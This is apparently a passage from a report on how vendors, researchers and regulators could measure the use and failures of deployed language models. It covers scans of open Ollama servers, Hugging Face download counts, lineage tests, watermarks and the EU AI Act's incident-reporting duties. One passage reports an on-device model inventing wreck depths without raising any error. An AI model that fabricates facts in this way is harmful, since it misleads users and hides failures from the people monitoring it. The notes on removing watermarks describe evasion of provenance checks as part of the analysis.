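Cheu and colleagues note that adding the noise once, to the total, gives much more accurate results. If each phone can add at most one to a count, the standard method with ε = 1 adds an error of about 1.4 phones, however many phones take part. A vendor could then notice ten faulty phones in a million if it had already thought of the fault and had a reliable way to detect it.

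Finding a fault that nobody has listed is harder. Software that discovers the categories itself must withhold the rare ones, as Anthropic's Clio does with small clusters, and a strange new failure would be among those withheld. Google's slides, published by USENIX (2026), give the example of a set of recordings in which the label "alien encounter" is too rare to release.

### Bug reports and crash logs

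Vendors therefore tend to learn of rare faults when somebody complains. In October 2026, the developer of a diving app complained on Apple's *Foundation Models* forum that the PCC model had refused to extract basic facts, such as a wreck's name and depth, from web pages about sunken warships. One of the ships was a destroyer that is now an artificial reef. The same request worked for a ship lost in a cyclone. The developer had sent Apple 11 files with the transcripts and an explanation of each failure.

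Apple asks developers for such transcripts because without them it "can hardly take any action". Apple can learn more about the cause of a fault from one careful report like this than from millions of noisy answers, but the report does not show how common the fault is. Such a report also depends on a developer willing to run dozens of tests and write up the results.

The developer also tried the on-device model with looser safety settings. It never refused, but it made up facts about the wrecks. Software can count refusals because they produce errors, but a response with an invented depth takes the normal time, has a normal length and returns no error code. It wouldn't appear in crash logs either. A developer who looked only at error counts would therefore think the model that invented facts was the more reliable of the two.

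A vendor can at least act once it knows about a fault. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, a phone keeps the old version of a model for up to three days after an update, so it can switch back if the new one runs into an error. That helps if the new model fails to load, but three days is probably too short for divers to notice wrong depths and for their complaints to reach Google. Once the old version is gone, Google would have to send a corrected model, which it can do because it still controls the phone's software.

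## Estimating open-weight use from outside

Google can count how often apps call Gemini Nano because it controls the phone's software, but nobody has that control over an open-weight model on someone else's server. Outsiders have to estimate its use from the traces some users leave, such as a server open to the internet, a download, a modified copy on a public website or a request sent through a model-routing service.

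### Scanning the internet for open servers

Most scans look for Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. The owner can change one setting to let other machines connect, perhaps to use an office server from home. Ollama's local API doesn't require a password, so anyone on the internet can then connect unless a firewall blocks access.

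A scanner tries to connect to huge numbers of internet addresses, usually on port 11434, Ollama's default. If Ollama responds, the scanner requests a list of the models stored on the machine, and sometimes a list of those currently loaded. It saves the lists with the time and the address, then looks up which network the address belongs to.

*Silent Brothers*, by the security research group SentinelLABS, covers 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps the internet. The scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Another 36% appeared only once.

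SentinelLABS attributes most of the "activity" to the persistent hosts, but an observation shows only that the scanner could reach the server. A server that stayed online but idle for months would look much busier than one that answered a million prompts on the only day it was reachable.

The total probably counts some machines several times, because home internet providers often give a customer a new address. If 20,000 machines each changed address every seven weeks, a year of scanning would count about 150,000 hosts.

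SentinelLABS also tried to classify each server by network type. One method placed 56% of servers on the fixed-line networks of telecoms companies, which include home internet providers, and left 19% unclassified. Another placed 32% on telecoms and home networks and 32% with the largest cloud companies, and left 16% unclassified. Both methods identify only the network, so a server at a cloud company could belong to a hospital or a student.

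### Why the counts disagree

Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes a snapshot of 21,100 hosts from one day in September 2025. More than half were on one of Amazon's networks, where over 70% of hosts offered at least 49 different services each. No host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. Censys suspected that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers. Excluding every host with more than 45 services left 10,600. Censys then sent two harmless questions to the models on those hosts, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

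A decoy with a single service would pass that filter. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes one with no language model behind it. It listed several models, including a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and waited a realistic time before answering. A more elaborate version could also do simple sums and repeat a phrase on request. Four of these decoys ran for 84 days, and a scanner could have counted each as a Qwen host.

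Scanners also differ in what they recognise. In September, when Censys found 21,100 Ollama hosts, the security group Cisco Talos found only 1,139 through Shodan, another search engine for internet-connected machines. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that the same Shodan query returned over 25,000 in April 2026, and argues that better recognition by Shodan cannot explain the whole increase. But better recognition probably explains most of it, because Censys's September count was already close to Shodan's April count.

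The newest count is lower. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, with the most in Germany (1,306) (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). Owners may have closed some servers since April, but a different choice of ports or filters could also produce a drop of that size. For example, over a quarter of the hosts in the Censys snapshot were not on Ollama's default port, so a scan of that port alone would miss them.

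| Scan | Period | Ollama hosts |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 in total |
| Xu and colleagues, cited by Elzer and colleagues | 362 days | 152,137 in total |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys |
| Cisco Talos, through Shodan | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, through Shodan | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
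| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

Larger numbers in the news usually cover other software. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 exposed systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 the previous October. Nearly 114,000 of them ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and more than 54,000 were control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent. Such tools can send requests to a closed model on somebody else's servers, so this isn't a count of machines running open weights. In a preview of the same research, Censys (2026) reported 294,000 addresses for 43 products.

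### What is on an open server

Scans are better at showing which models people install. In the SentinelLABS data, Meta's Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days. Of the compression formats, 72% stored each weight in about 4 bits, compared with 19% for 16-bit formats. Since many people run 4-bit copies, a developer could test its model's safeguards on one.

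The lists do not show which models people use. By the end of the study, the average server listed four models, and its owner may have tried three of them only once. About 48% of hosts had a model that could call tools, but this does not show whether a server is used to sort a family's photographs or a clinic's referrals.

Some entries in the lists are also false. Rapid7 found the names `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` and `claude-3-opus` on 1,190 servers. These are closed models, so the entries were probably small open models that had been given those names. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud, and the local machine only forwards requests to it. And 4,209 of the 7,675 servers showed signs that strangers had accessed them. Strangers can add models to an open server, so its list may not reflect the owner's choices.

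Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. In the Censys test, the most common answer to one question, at about 9% of replies, was that the model was DeepSeek-R1. The full R1 needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but only about 0.2% of the running models that Censys measured took up more than 200 gigabytes. So most of those replies probably came from much smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen or Llama models on R1's answers. Another server replied that it was ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.

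### How many servers a scan misses

A scan for Ollama finds machines that somebody left open, usually by mistake. It misses machines behind a company firewall, those running other programs, and commercial hosts such as Fireworks, which require an API key.

Ollama's chief executive gives much larger figures in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* (Morgan, 2026), saying that about 10 million developers use Ollama each month and that together they use trillions of tokens a day. The November scan found fewer than one open server for every thousand of those developers. Some of the tokens may come from Ollama's cloud, and the company has an interest in reporting large numbers. Even if the real figure were a tenth of Morgan's, the scans would cover only a small fraction of Ollama's users.

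That would matter less if the open servers were typical. Suppose 100,000 servers run Llama and 200,000 run Qwen. If 1% of the Llama owners leave their servers open, a scan finds 1,000. If the Qwen owners are more careful and only 0.4% do, it finds 800, and Llama looks more popular with half as many servers. In general, a scan gives

open servers = all servers × share left open

and nobody knows the second factor for any model family. Repeated scans do not fix this. The rankings in the SentinelLABS study were very stable, but they would also be stable if Qwen's users were more careful every month.

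### Who makes the copies people download

Download counts include many people whose servers no scan could reach, though not every downloaded model gets used. They also show how often people choose a model that someone has modified. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face went to models at least two modifications away from the original, such as a compressed copy of a fine-tuned model.

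The study draws on Hugging Face's records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. These records are cleaner than the public counts because they include each user at most once per model per day. Automatic downloads remain a problem. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small, outdated model called OPT-125M as part of its testing. The main analysis therefore counts a download only if the model was less than a year old. This removes a lot of automatic traffic, but it also excludes real use of older models, such as downloads by a hospital that has spent eighteen months testing one model and has good reason to stay with it.

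Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads. By 2025 their combined share was marginal, and DeepSeek and Qwen together had about 14%. Volunteer groups and small companies also compress or repackage other people's models, and three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of recent downloads. Many users therefore get a model from someone who didn't train it, and that intermediary may know more about the model's popularity than the original developer does.

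To measure concentration, *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the developers' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index is 1 if one developer has all the downloads and 0.01 if a hundred developers have equal shares. It fell sharply in 2023 and 2024, while hobbyists were adapting image generators, and began to rise again in 2025.

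The result depends on who gets credit for a modified model. Suppose three volunteers each compress the same Qwen model, and each copy receives 20% of all downloads. Together, the copies add 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 to the index if the volunteers count as separate developers, but 0.6² = 0.36 if all the downloads count as Qwen's. The study uses each rule in different analyses. To credit the original developer, it traces each model's listed parent back to the original model. If a merged model has several parents, the first one listed gets all the credit.

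Text-generation models accounted for only about 20% of 2025 downloads among the most popular models on Hugging Face. Many of the other downloads were of image generators or small models that classify text or help search engines compare documents. A developer's share of all Hugging Face downloads is therefore a poor measure of how many people talk to its models.

### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the same website to map which models descend from which. It searched the descriptions of 1.86 million models for tags in which uploaders name the parent model. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 published descendants over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's original, five were fine-tuned models and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

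IBM could use such a tree to see where to look if it discovers a fault in Granite. But the tree depends on what uploaders choose to declare, so a derivative looks like a new model if someone leaves out the tag. About a third of the models had no model card, the page where developers normally explain what a model is and how to use it. Private derivatives, such as Cursor's Composer 2, don't appear in the tree.

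Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to child, sometimes departing from the parent's terms. Moonshot's licence, for example, requires large users to display the original model's name. If an uploader drops that clause, a company that downloads the copy may never learn of the requirement, and the original developer loses one of its few ways to find large users.

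The number of models derived from an open-weight model is also a poor guide to how much it is used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed roughly half of the models on Hugging Face. Even if a model has a thousand descendants, most of them may be experiments that only their makers have run.

### Traffic through routers

Routers come closer to measuring use, because they handle actual requests. OpenRouter uses its token counts and its labelled sample of prompts to publish model rankings and some information about what people do with the models. Scans and download counts can't provide information about what people do with them.

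The rankings cover only the customers of one router, mostly people who write their own software and want to switch easily between models. They omit a bank that reaches Qwen through a cloud contract and a student who runs it on a laptop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* considered OpenRouter's data but did not use it, because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere.

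That bias can be large. Suppose customers send 100 billion tokens a day to each of two models. Five cloud companies offer the first, so only 5% of its traffic goes through the router. Few other services offer the second, and 60% of its traffic goes through the router. The router's figures would show 5 billion tokens a day for the first and 60 billion for the second, although people use them equally.

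Routers also count a product's traffic under the name of the model it requests. If Cursor sent requests for Composer 2 through a router, they would appear as Composer traffic, and the router's operator would need to know that Composer 2 is derived from Kimi to add them to Kimi's total.

### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

When a model has no declared parent model, researchers can look for evidence of one in its weights. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

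A simple way to check whether one model was fine-tuned from another is to compare the order of the units in their layers. Each layer contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. There is no reason for separately trained models to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned copy mostly keeps its parent's order.

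The researcher calculates how closely the units of models A and B match, position by position. Next, the researcher shuffles the units of A at random, calculates the match again, and repeats this many times. If the models are unrelated, the original order should do no better than the shuffled ones. With *m* shuffles, of which *k* match B at least as well as the original order does, the probability of such a good result by chance is

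p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 999 shuffles does as well, *p* is 1 in 1,000, which is good evidence that the models are related.

This test needs the weights of both models, so it couldn't have exposed the origin of Composer 2, whose weights Cursor didn't release. Someone publishing a copy could hide its origin from this simple version by shuffling the units first. Existing methods also struggle with merged models, because most of them assume a single parent. They usually fail if a company trains a new model on an old one's answers, because the two share no weights. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that works without access to the weights and might help in that case.

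Running such tests on all of Hugging Face would be a much bigger job. The 1.86 million models in the family-tree study form about 1.7 trillion pairs, and comparing each model with only 50 well-known originals would still take 93 million tests. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, chance alone could produce about 93,000 false matches, so researchers would need a much stricter threshold and many more shuffles per test. The method is more practical for checking a specific suspicion, such as whether one popular model is a copy of Qwen.

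### Watermarks in weights

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by adding a watermark before release, for example by changing the weights very slightly in a secret pattern. Suppose the developer picks a million weights, assigns each a random plus or minus sign, and moves each weight by 0.001 in that direction. To check a suspected copy, the developer multiplies each of those weights in the copy by its secret sign and averages the results.

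In an unrelated model the positive and negative products nearly cancel. If a typical weight is about 0.02 in size, the average will usually be within a few hundred-thousandths of zero, because

0.02 / √1,000,000 = 0.00002

In a marked copy, the average will be close to 0.001, which is 50 times as large. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but those changes are unrelated to the secret signs, so the mark can survive a good deal of it. The mark does not carry over to a new model trained on the marked model's answers. Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker may remove even the more durable watermarks by combining several kinds of modification.

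The developer could instead train the model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. Testing for the reply requires no access to the weights, so Moonshot could have tried such a phrase on Composer 2, and a scanner could use one to identify a model listed as `gpt-4o`. Further training may remove this behavior, so a model that fails to give the reply might still be a copy.

Developers have to add either kind of watermark before people download the model. Casper and colleagues found no mention of a method for tracing copies in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including Qwen3. A developer might keep a watermark secret, so this doesn't prove that the models have none.

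### Watermarks in text

Another kind of watermark is in the text a model writes. In a common design, the software that picks each token uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

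Ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about T/2 green ones, with a typical chance variation of √T/2. If *g* is the number of green tokens, the strength of the evidence is

z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2)

A 200-token passage with 130 green tokens has z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Ordinary text would score that high by chance less than once in 50,000 passages. A 20-token message with the same proportion, 13 green tokens, is nearly useless as evidence because ordinary text would have at least that many about 13% of the time.

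This works well when the developer runs the model. With open weights, the user's own software picks the tokens, so the user can leave the watermark out. Researchers have tried to train the preference for green tokens into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning or merging can make current watermarks of this kind undetectable. People routinely make these changes without meaning to hide where a model came from.

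Even a watermark that nobody could remove would show only part of a model's use. Researchers could search for it in public web pages and estimate how many the model had written, but they could not check an insurer's internal letters or a patient's private conversation. They would again learn most about the users who publish the model's output.

### Four ways to count Qwen

Some published figures for Qwen count downloads, and others count exposed hosts. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Qwen's own page received 4.6% of Hugging Face downloads of models less than a year old. One compressed copy of a small Qwen model accounted for 0.9%. If someone else uploaded that copy, the 4.6% excludes it, but researchers who credit downloads to the original developer would count it for Qwen. SentinelLABS and Censys found 40,694 exposed hosts with both Qwen2 and Llama models, so at least that many had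 a Qwen2 model.

The figures also differ in which models they include under "Qwen". The small R1 models that DeepSeek built on Qwen are on DeepSeek's Hugging Face page, so their downloads normally count for DeepSeek. But Ollama labels the same models `qwen2`, so a scanner that relies on the label counts them for Qwen.

The table shows how five invented users would appear in each count over one month.

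| User | Downloads | New derivatives | Exposed hosts | Router tokens | Tokens actually processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who downloads a compressed Qwen model to a laptop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 million |
| University lab that gets Qwen from Ollama's library and leaves its server open | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 million |
| Insurer that downloads Qwen once and copies it to 50 servers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 billion |
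| Start-up whose app reaches Qwen through a router and a hosting company | 1, by the hosting company | 0 | 0 | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Hobbyist who uploads ten compressed versions and never runs them | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2 billion | 7.051 billion |

Adding four downloads, ten derivatives and one host gives a meaningless total of 15. The insurer accounts for most of the use of Qwen but leaves the same trace as the student. The hobbyist, who never uses the model, produces all ten derivatives. The start-up appears twice, once in the router's tokens and once in the hosting company's download. If that company published its own token count, the same 2 billion tokens would be counted again.

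Converting downloads and exposed hosts to tokens would require knowing how many tokens each typically represents. In the table, one download represents anywhere from zero to 5 billion tokens. The average would depend almost entirely on how many of the downloaders were insurers, which the download count doesn't show. Without a total for use, nobody can calculate a failure rate for Qwen from an incident database.

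A survey could supply some of the missing numbers. Researchers could ask a random sample of organisations which models they run, how they got them and how many tokens they process, then use the answers to estimate what share of Qwen servers a scan finds. If a scan found one in 500, then 1,000 exposed servers would suggest about 500,000 in all. Researchers would have to repeat the survey as usage changed, and the results would depend on organisations knowing which model is inside the software they bought.

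## What the law requires companies to record and pass on

An insurer that runs Qwen on fifty of its own servers usually has no legal duty to tell anyone it is doing so, so outsiders have to estimate how much such use there is. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, monitor their systems and report failures. But most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and many have not yet taken effect.

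### Which systems the AI Act covers

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do. A research tool for law firms meets neither test, so the Act doesn't require anyone to monitor how often it invents court cases.

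The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the language model inside an app would probably count as a significant change, so few AI apps are likely to stay exempt for long.

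artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the start date for incident reports as 2 August 2026, because the postponement did not cover that article. However, the postponement did cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably can't bind anyone before December 2027.

### Logs and monitoring

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically while it runs. The Act specifies the minimum contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The maker of a triage app can therefore decide whether its log includes the symptoms a nurse typed or only the time and the result.

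Providers and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires a deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider "where relevant". If a deployer, such as a hospital, has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

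The provider has a broader duty under the European Commission's *Article 72*. It must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources. This is the closest the Act comes to flight data monitoring, because it covers ordinary performance as well as accidents. But each provider monitors only its own product, so if forty companies build high-risk apps on one model, they will have forty monitoring plans, and the Act doesn't require anyone to combine the results.

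The results may not be comparable either. The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies could adapt their plans to their own organisation. One triage company might therefore count how often nurses overrule its app, while another counts complaints.

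### Reports of serious incidents

According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a serious incident is a failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
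- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns.

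The reporting system will miss many early warnings because providers have to report only harm that has already occurred. If a nurse notices that the app has underestimated the severity of a heart attack and overrules it, the provider has no serious incident to report, whereas an airline would record an equivalent near miss. Incident reports also don't record how often each app is used, so five deaths linked to one app and two linked to another do not show which is safer.

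### What suppliers owe each other

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system that it did not make. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that turned a general office chatbot into a triage tool would become the provider of that tool.

The chatbot's original provider would then have to help the hospital. Under the Omnibus, this help can include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified, perhaps in just one sentence of its terms, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

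Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how the requirement will work when an app company downloads the weights. The model's developer may not know that the app exists, and a public licence may not contain the information the Act requires.

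The developer must give the required information to the maker of the app. It can ask for usage data in return, but Article 25 does not entitle it to any.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 53, a developer must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. None of these duties requires the developer to find out how people use the model.

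Open models are exempt from the first two duties if their weights, architecture and instructions are public and the licence is free and open. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts use above a certain scale. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, because it requires larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement.

The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and track, document and report serious incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents does not address these incident duties, because it covers only high-risk systems.

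Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The 2025 guidelines suggest this test:

computing power used for the modification / computing power used to train the original > 1/3

Fine-tuning on a few thousand triage notes would use far less than one third of the original model's training compute. Cursor's Composer 2 would easily exceed that threshold. Its Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original (0.75 / 0.25 = 3). If Composer counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor would have the duties of a model provider, but only for the changes it made. It still wouldn't have to tell Moonshot how the model performs.

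### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code, developers of models with systemic risk should keep monitoring them after release. Suggested methods include collecting users' feedback, running reporting channels and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

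Some of the suggested methods also suit open-weight models because they don't require access to prompts. A developer can watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use its model. It can also tell companies that build on the model how to report an incident. These methods can reveal a popular criminal tool but are unlikely to reveal a mistake in one hospital's private records.

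OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the Code, lists the ways the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, and notifications from regulators or the press. Automated monitoring can't cover copies of OpenAI's open-weight models on other people's servers.

### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, though a recall order would have little effect on an open-weight model. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

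The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose model and application come from the same company or group. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain data the office needs to check compliance. Such an order could matter most under zero data retention.

National authorities normally supervise an application if a company other than the model's developer builds it. The AI Office could therefore investigate Anthropic's own Claude app, but national authorities would normally handle a recruitment tool that another firm built on Claude. An investigator looking for the same fault in both might need help from two or more authorities.

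All these powers let officials request data when they have a reason, but none requires companies to report usage figures regularly. Officials may therefore not know what to ask for until someone reports a problem.

### When a triage app fails

Suppose that in January 2029 a woman arrives at a hospital with nausea and jaw pain. A nurse enters the symptoms in a triage app, which classifies her as able to wait, and she dies of a heart attack in the waiting room. A software company built the app by fine-tuning an open-weight model, and a cloud company hosts it. The app went on sale in October 2028, after the rules had started to apply.

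The software company sells the app under its own name, so it is the app's provider. The hospital is the deployer. The cloud company is a supplier to the software company, and the model's original developer is the provider of the model but not of the app.

| Company | Records it probably has | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (deployer) | Patient's notes, the app's result, what the nurse did | The software company, then any importer or distributor and the authorities |
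| Software company (provider of the app) | The app's logs, perhaps with the prompt and answer | The medical device authority |
| Cloud company (supplier) | Technical data; the text only if its settings and contract allow | Nobody, unless its contract requires it |
| Original developer (provider of the model) | Its own tests and training records | The AI Office, if the model has systemic risk and the developer learns of the death |

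To reconstruct the mistake, an investigator would need the hospital's notes, the app's log and the exact version of the model. The Act requires the hospital and the software company to keep the logs they control. But if the app recorded only "can wait" and the cloud company kept no text, nobody may be able to tell whether the mistake came from the model's processing of the symptoms or from the app leaving some of them out of the prompt.

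The app is almost certainly a medical device too, and for medical devices Article 73 limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. So the software company would report the death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also sets a 10-day limit. It is less clear whether the hospital must still notify an AI authority under Article 26. If it doesn't, the Act's early warning system could miss a death caused by AI unless the medical device authority passes the report on.

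The AI Act would become relevant again if the app failed women more often than men, since that could be unlawful discrimination. This is a realistic fault, because women having a heart attack are more likely than men to have jaw pain and nausea. One death would not prove this fault, so the software company would have to compare results for many patients, probably from several hospitals.

Nobody has to tell the model's original developer about the death. The software company might contact the developer for help with the investigation, and a developer of a model with systemic risk should have a channel for such reports. But if the software company had used a hobbyist's compressed copy, it might contact only the hobbyist, or nobody. The developer could then keep distributing a model with the same fault, and other companies could build triage apps on it.

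### Duties without data, and data without duties

The Act can require a company to monitor a system whose records it doesn't have. If the triage app ran on the hospital's own computers, the software company might never receive a log, but it would still have to monitor the app's performance.

The software company can meet that duty because it has a customer to ask. The hospital must monitor the app according to the instructions for use, so the software company can list in them what to measure. It can also require, as a condition of the sale, that the hospital send monthly figures. The hospital may resist, but both sides know they have to arrange something.

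The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk is in a much weaker position because it must track serious incidents among users it often cannot identify. It could comply by monitoring public sources and answering every report it receives, and still miss most of the harm. The objection that the law gives this duty to a party without the data is largely right in this case.

Lawmakers took more account of this in a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. If a system can readily produce such material, its provider must have reasonable safeguards and correct misuse that it observes or others report. The Omnibus explains that a provider that keeps control of the system, for instance by running it through a website, might monitor misuse, while the measures expected for an open-source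 release depend on how the provider distributes it. The developer of a downloadable image generator might have to publish a corrected version, but it wouldn't have to monitor how people use it on their own computers.

A cloud company that hosts the same model for two hundred app companies could notice that the model misreads one drug name in all their traffic. But as long as it only supplies computing services, Articles 26 and 72 do not require it to look, and its contracts may forbid it from looking.

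### California, New York and the White House

American rules cover a much narrower set of events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

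Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from loss of control over a model. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve something like help with a biological weapon, a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The death in the hospital would not qualify, and sixty similar deaths in sixty hospitals probably wouldn't either, even though the fault would be far more serious.

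New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline, giving large developers 72 hours to report an incident. This speeds up reports of incidents that a developer knows about but doesn't help the developer discover them.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state one regular report, which summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside their own companies. Neither law requires figures on how customers use a model or how often it gives wrong answers.

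The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether a developer monitors traffic on its own servers, but the terms Reuters described do not require companies to collect or share usage data.

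| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
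| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

### What privacy law lets companies share

The AI Act does not override the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A hospital that wants to send a patient's conversation to a model's developer needs a legal basis for sharing personal data, and a further exception because the data concern health. A legal duty to report can supply the basis, but the hospital must report only to the software company and the authorities, not to the original developer. It therefore needs another legal basis for sending the developer the conversation.

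The cloud company has even less freedom to share the text, because it normally handles it on its customer's instructions and can't decide by itself to show it to the developer. Doctors and lawyers also have professional duties of confidentiality, which can apply even where data protection law would permit sharing.

The Omnibus lets companies use health data and other sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if they don't give other parties access to the data. A hospital could rely on this rule to check whether the triage app underrates heart attacks in women, but not to send its patients' records to the software company, which might need data from ten hospitals to be sure of the pattern.

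There are good reasons for such limits. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) warns that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would restrict political freedom. It also describes commercial concerns that make hosts reluctant to disclose even which companies use a model.

Privacy law is a much weaker reason for withholding totals. Suppose the triage app assessed 40,000 patients in a year and nurses moved 600 of them up the queue. The hospital could report both numbers without identifying anyone, and the software company or the model's developer could compare the resulting 1.5% rate with those of other hospitals. Very small counts might still identify a patient, but data protection law does not apply to truly anonymous figures, so the hospital could share most of its totals if asked.

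## Whether anyone can assemble a fleet-wide picture

A hospital can probably measure an AI app's common mistakes from its own records, but not its rare ones. A hospital that can share its totals may still see no point in doing so if it thinks its own records are enough. A short calculation shows how much it would gain by combining them with those of other hospitals.

### Forty customers and one rare failure

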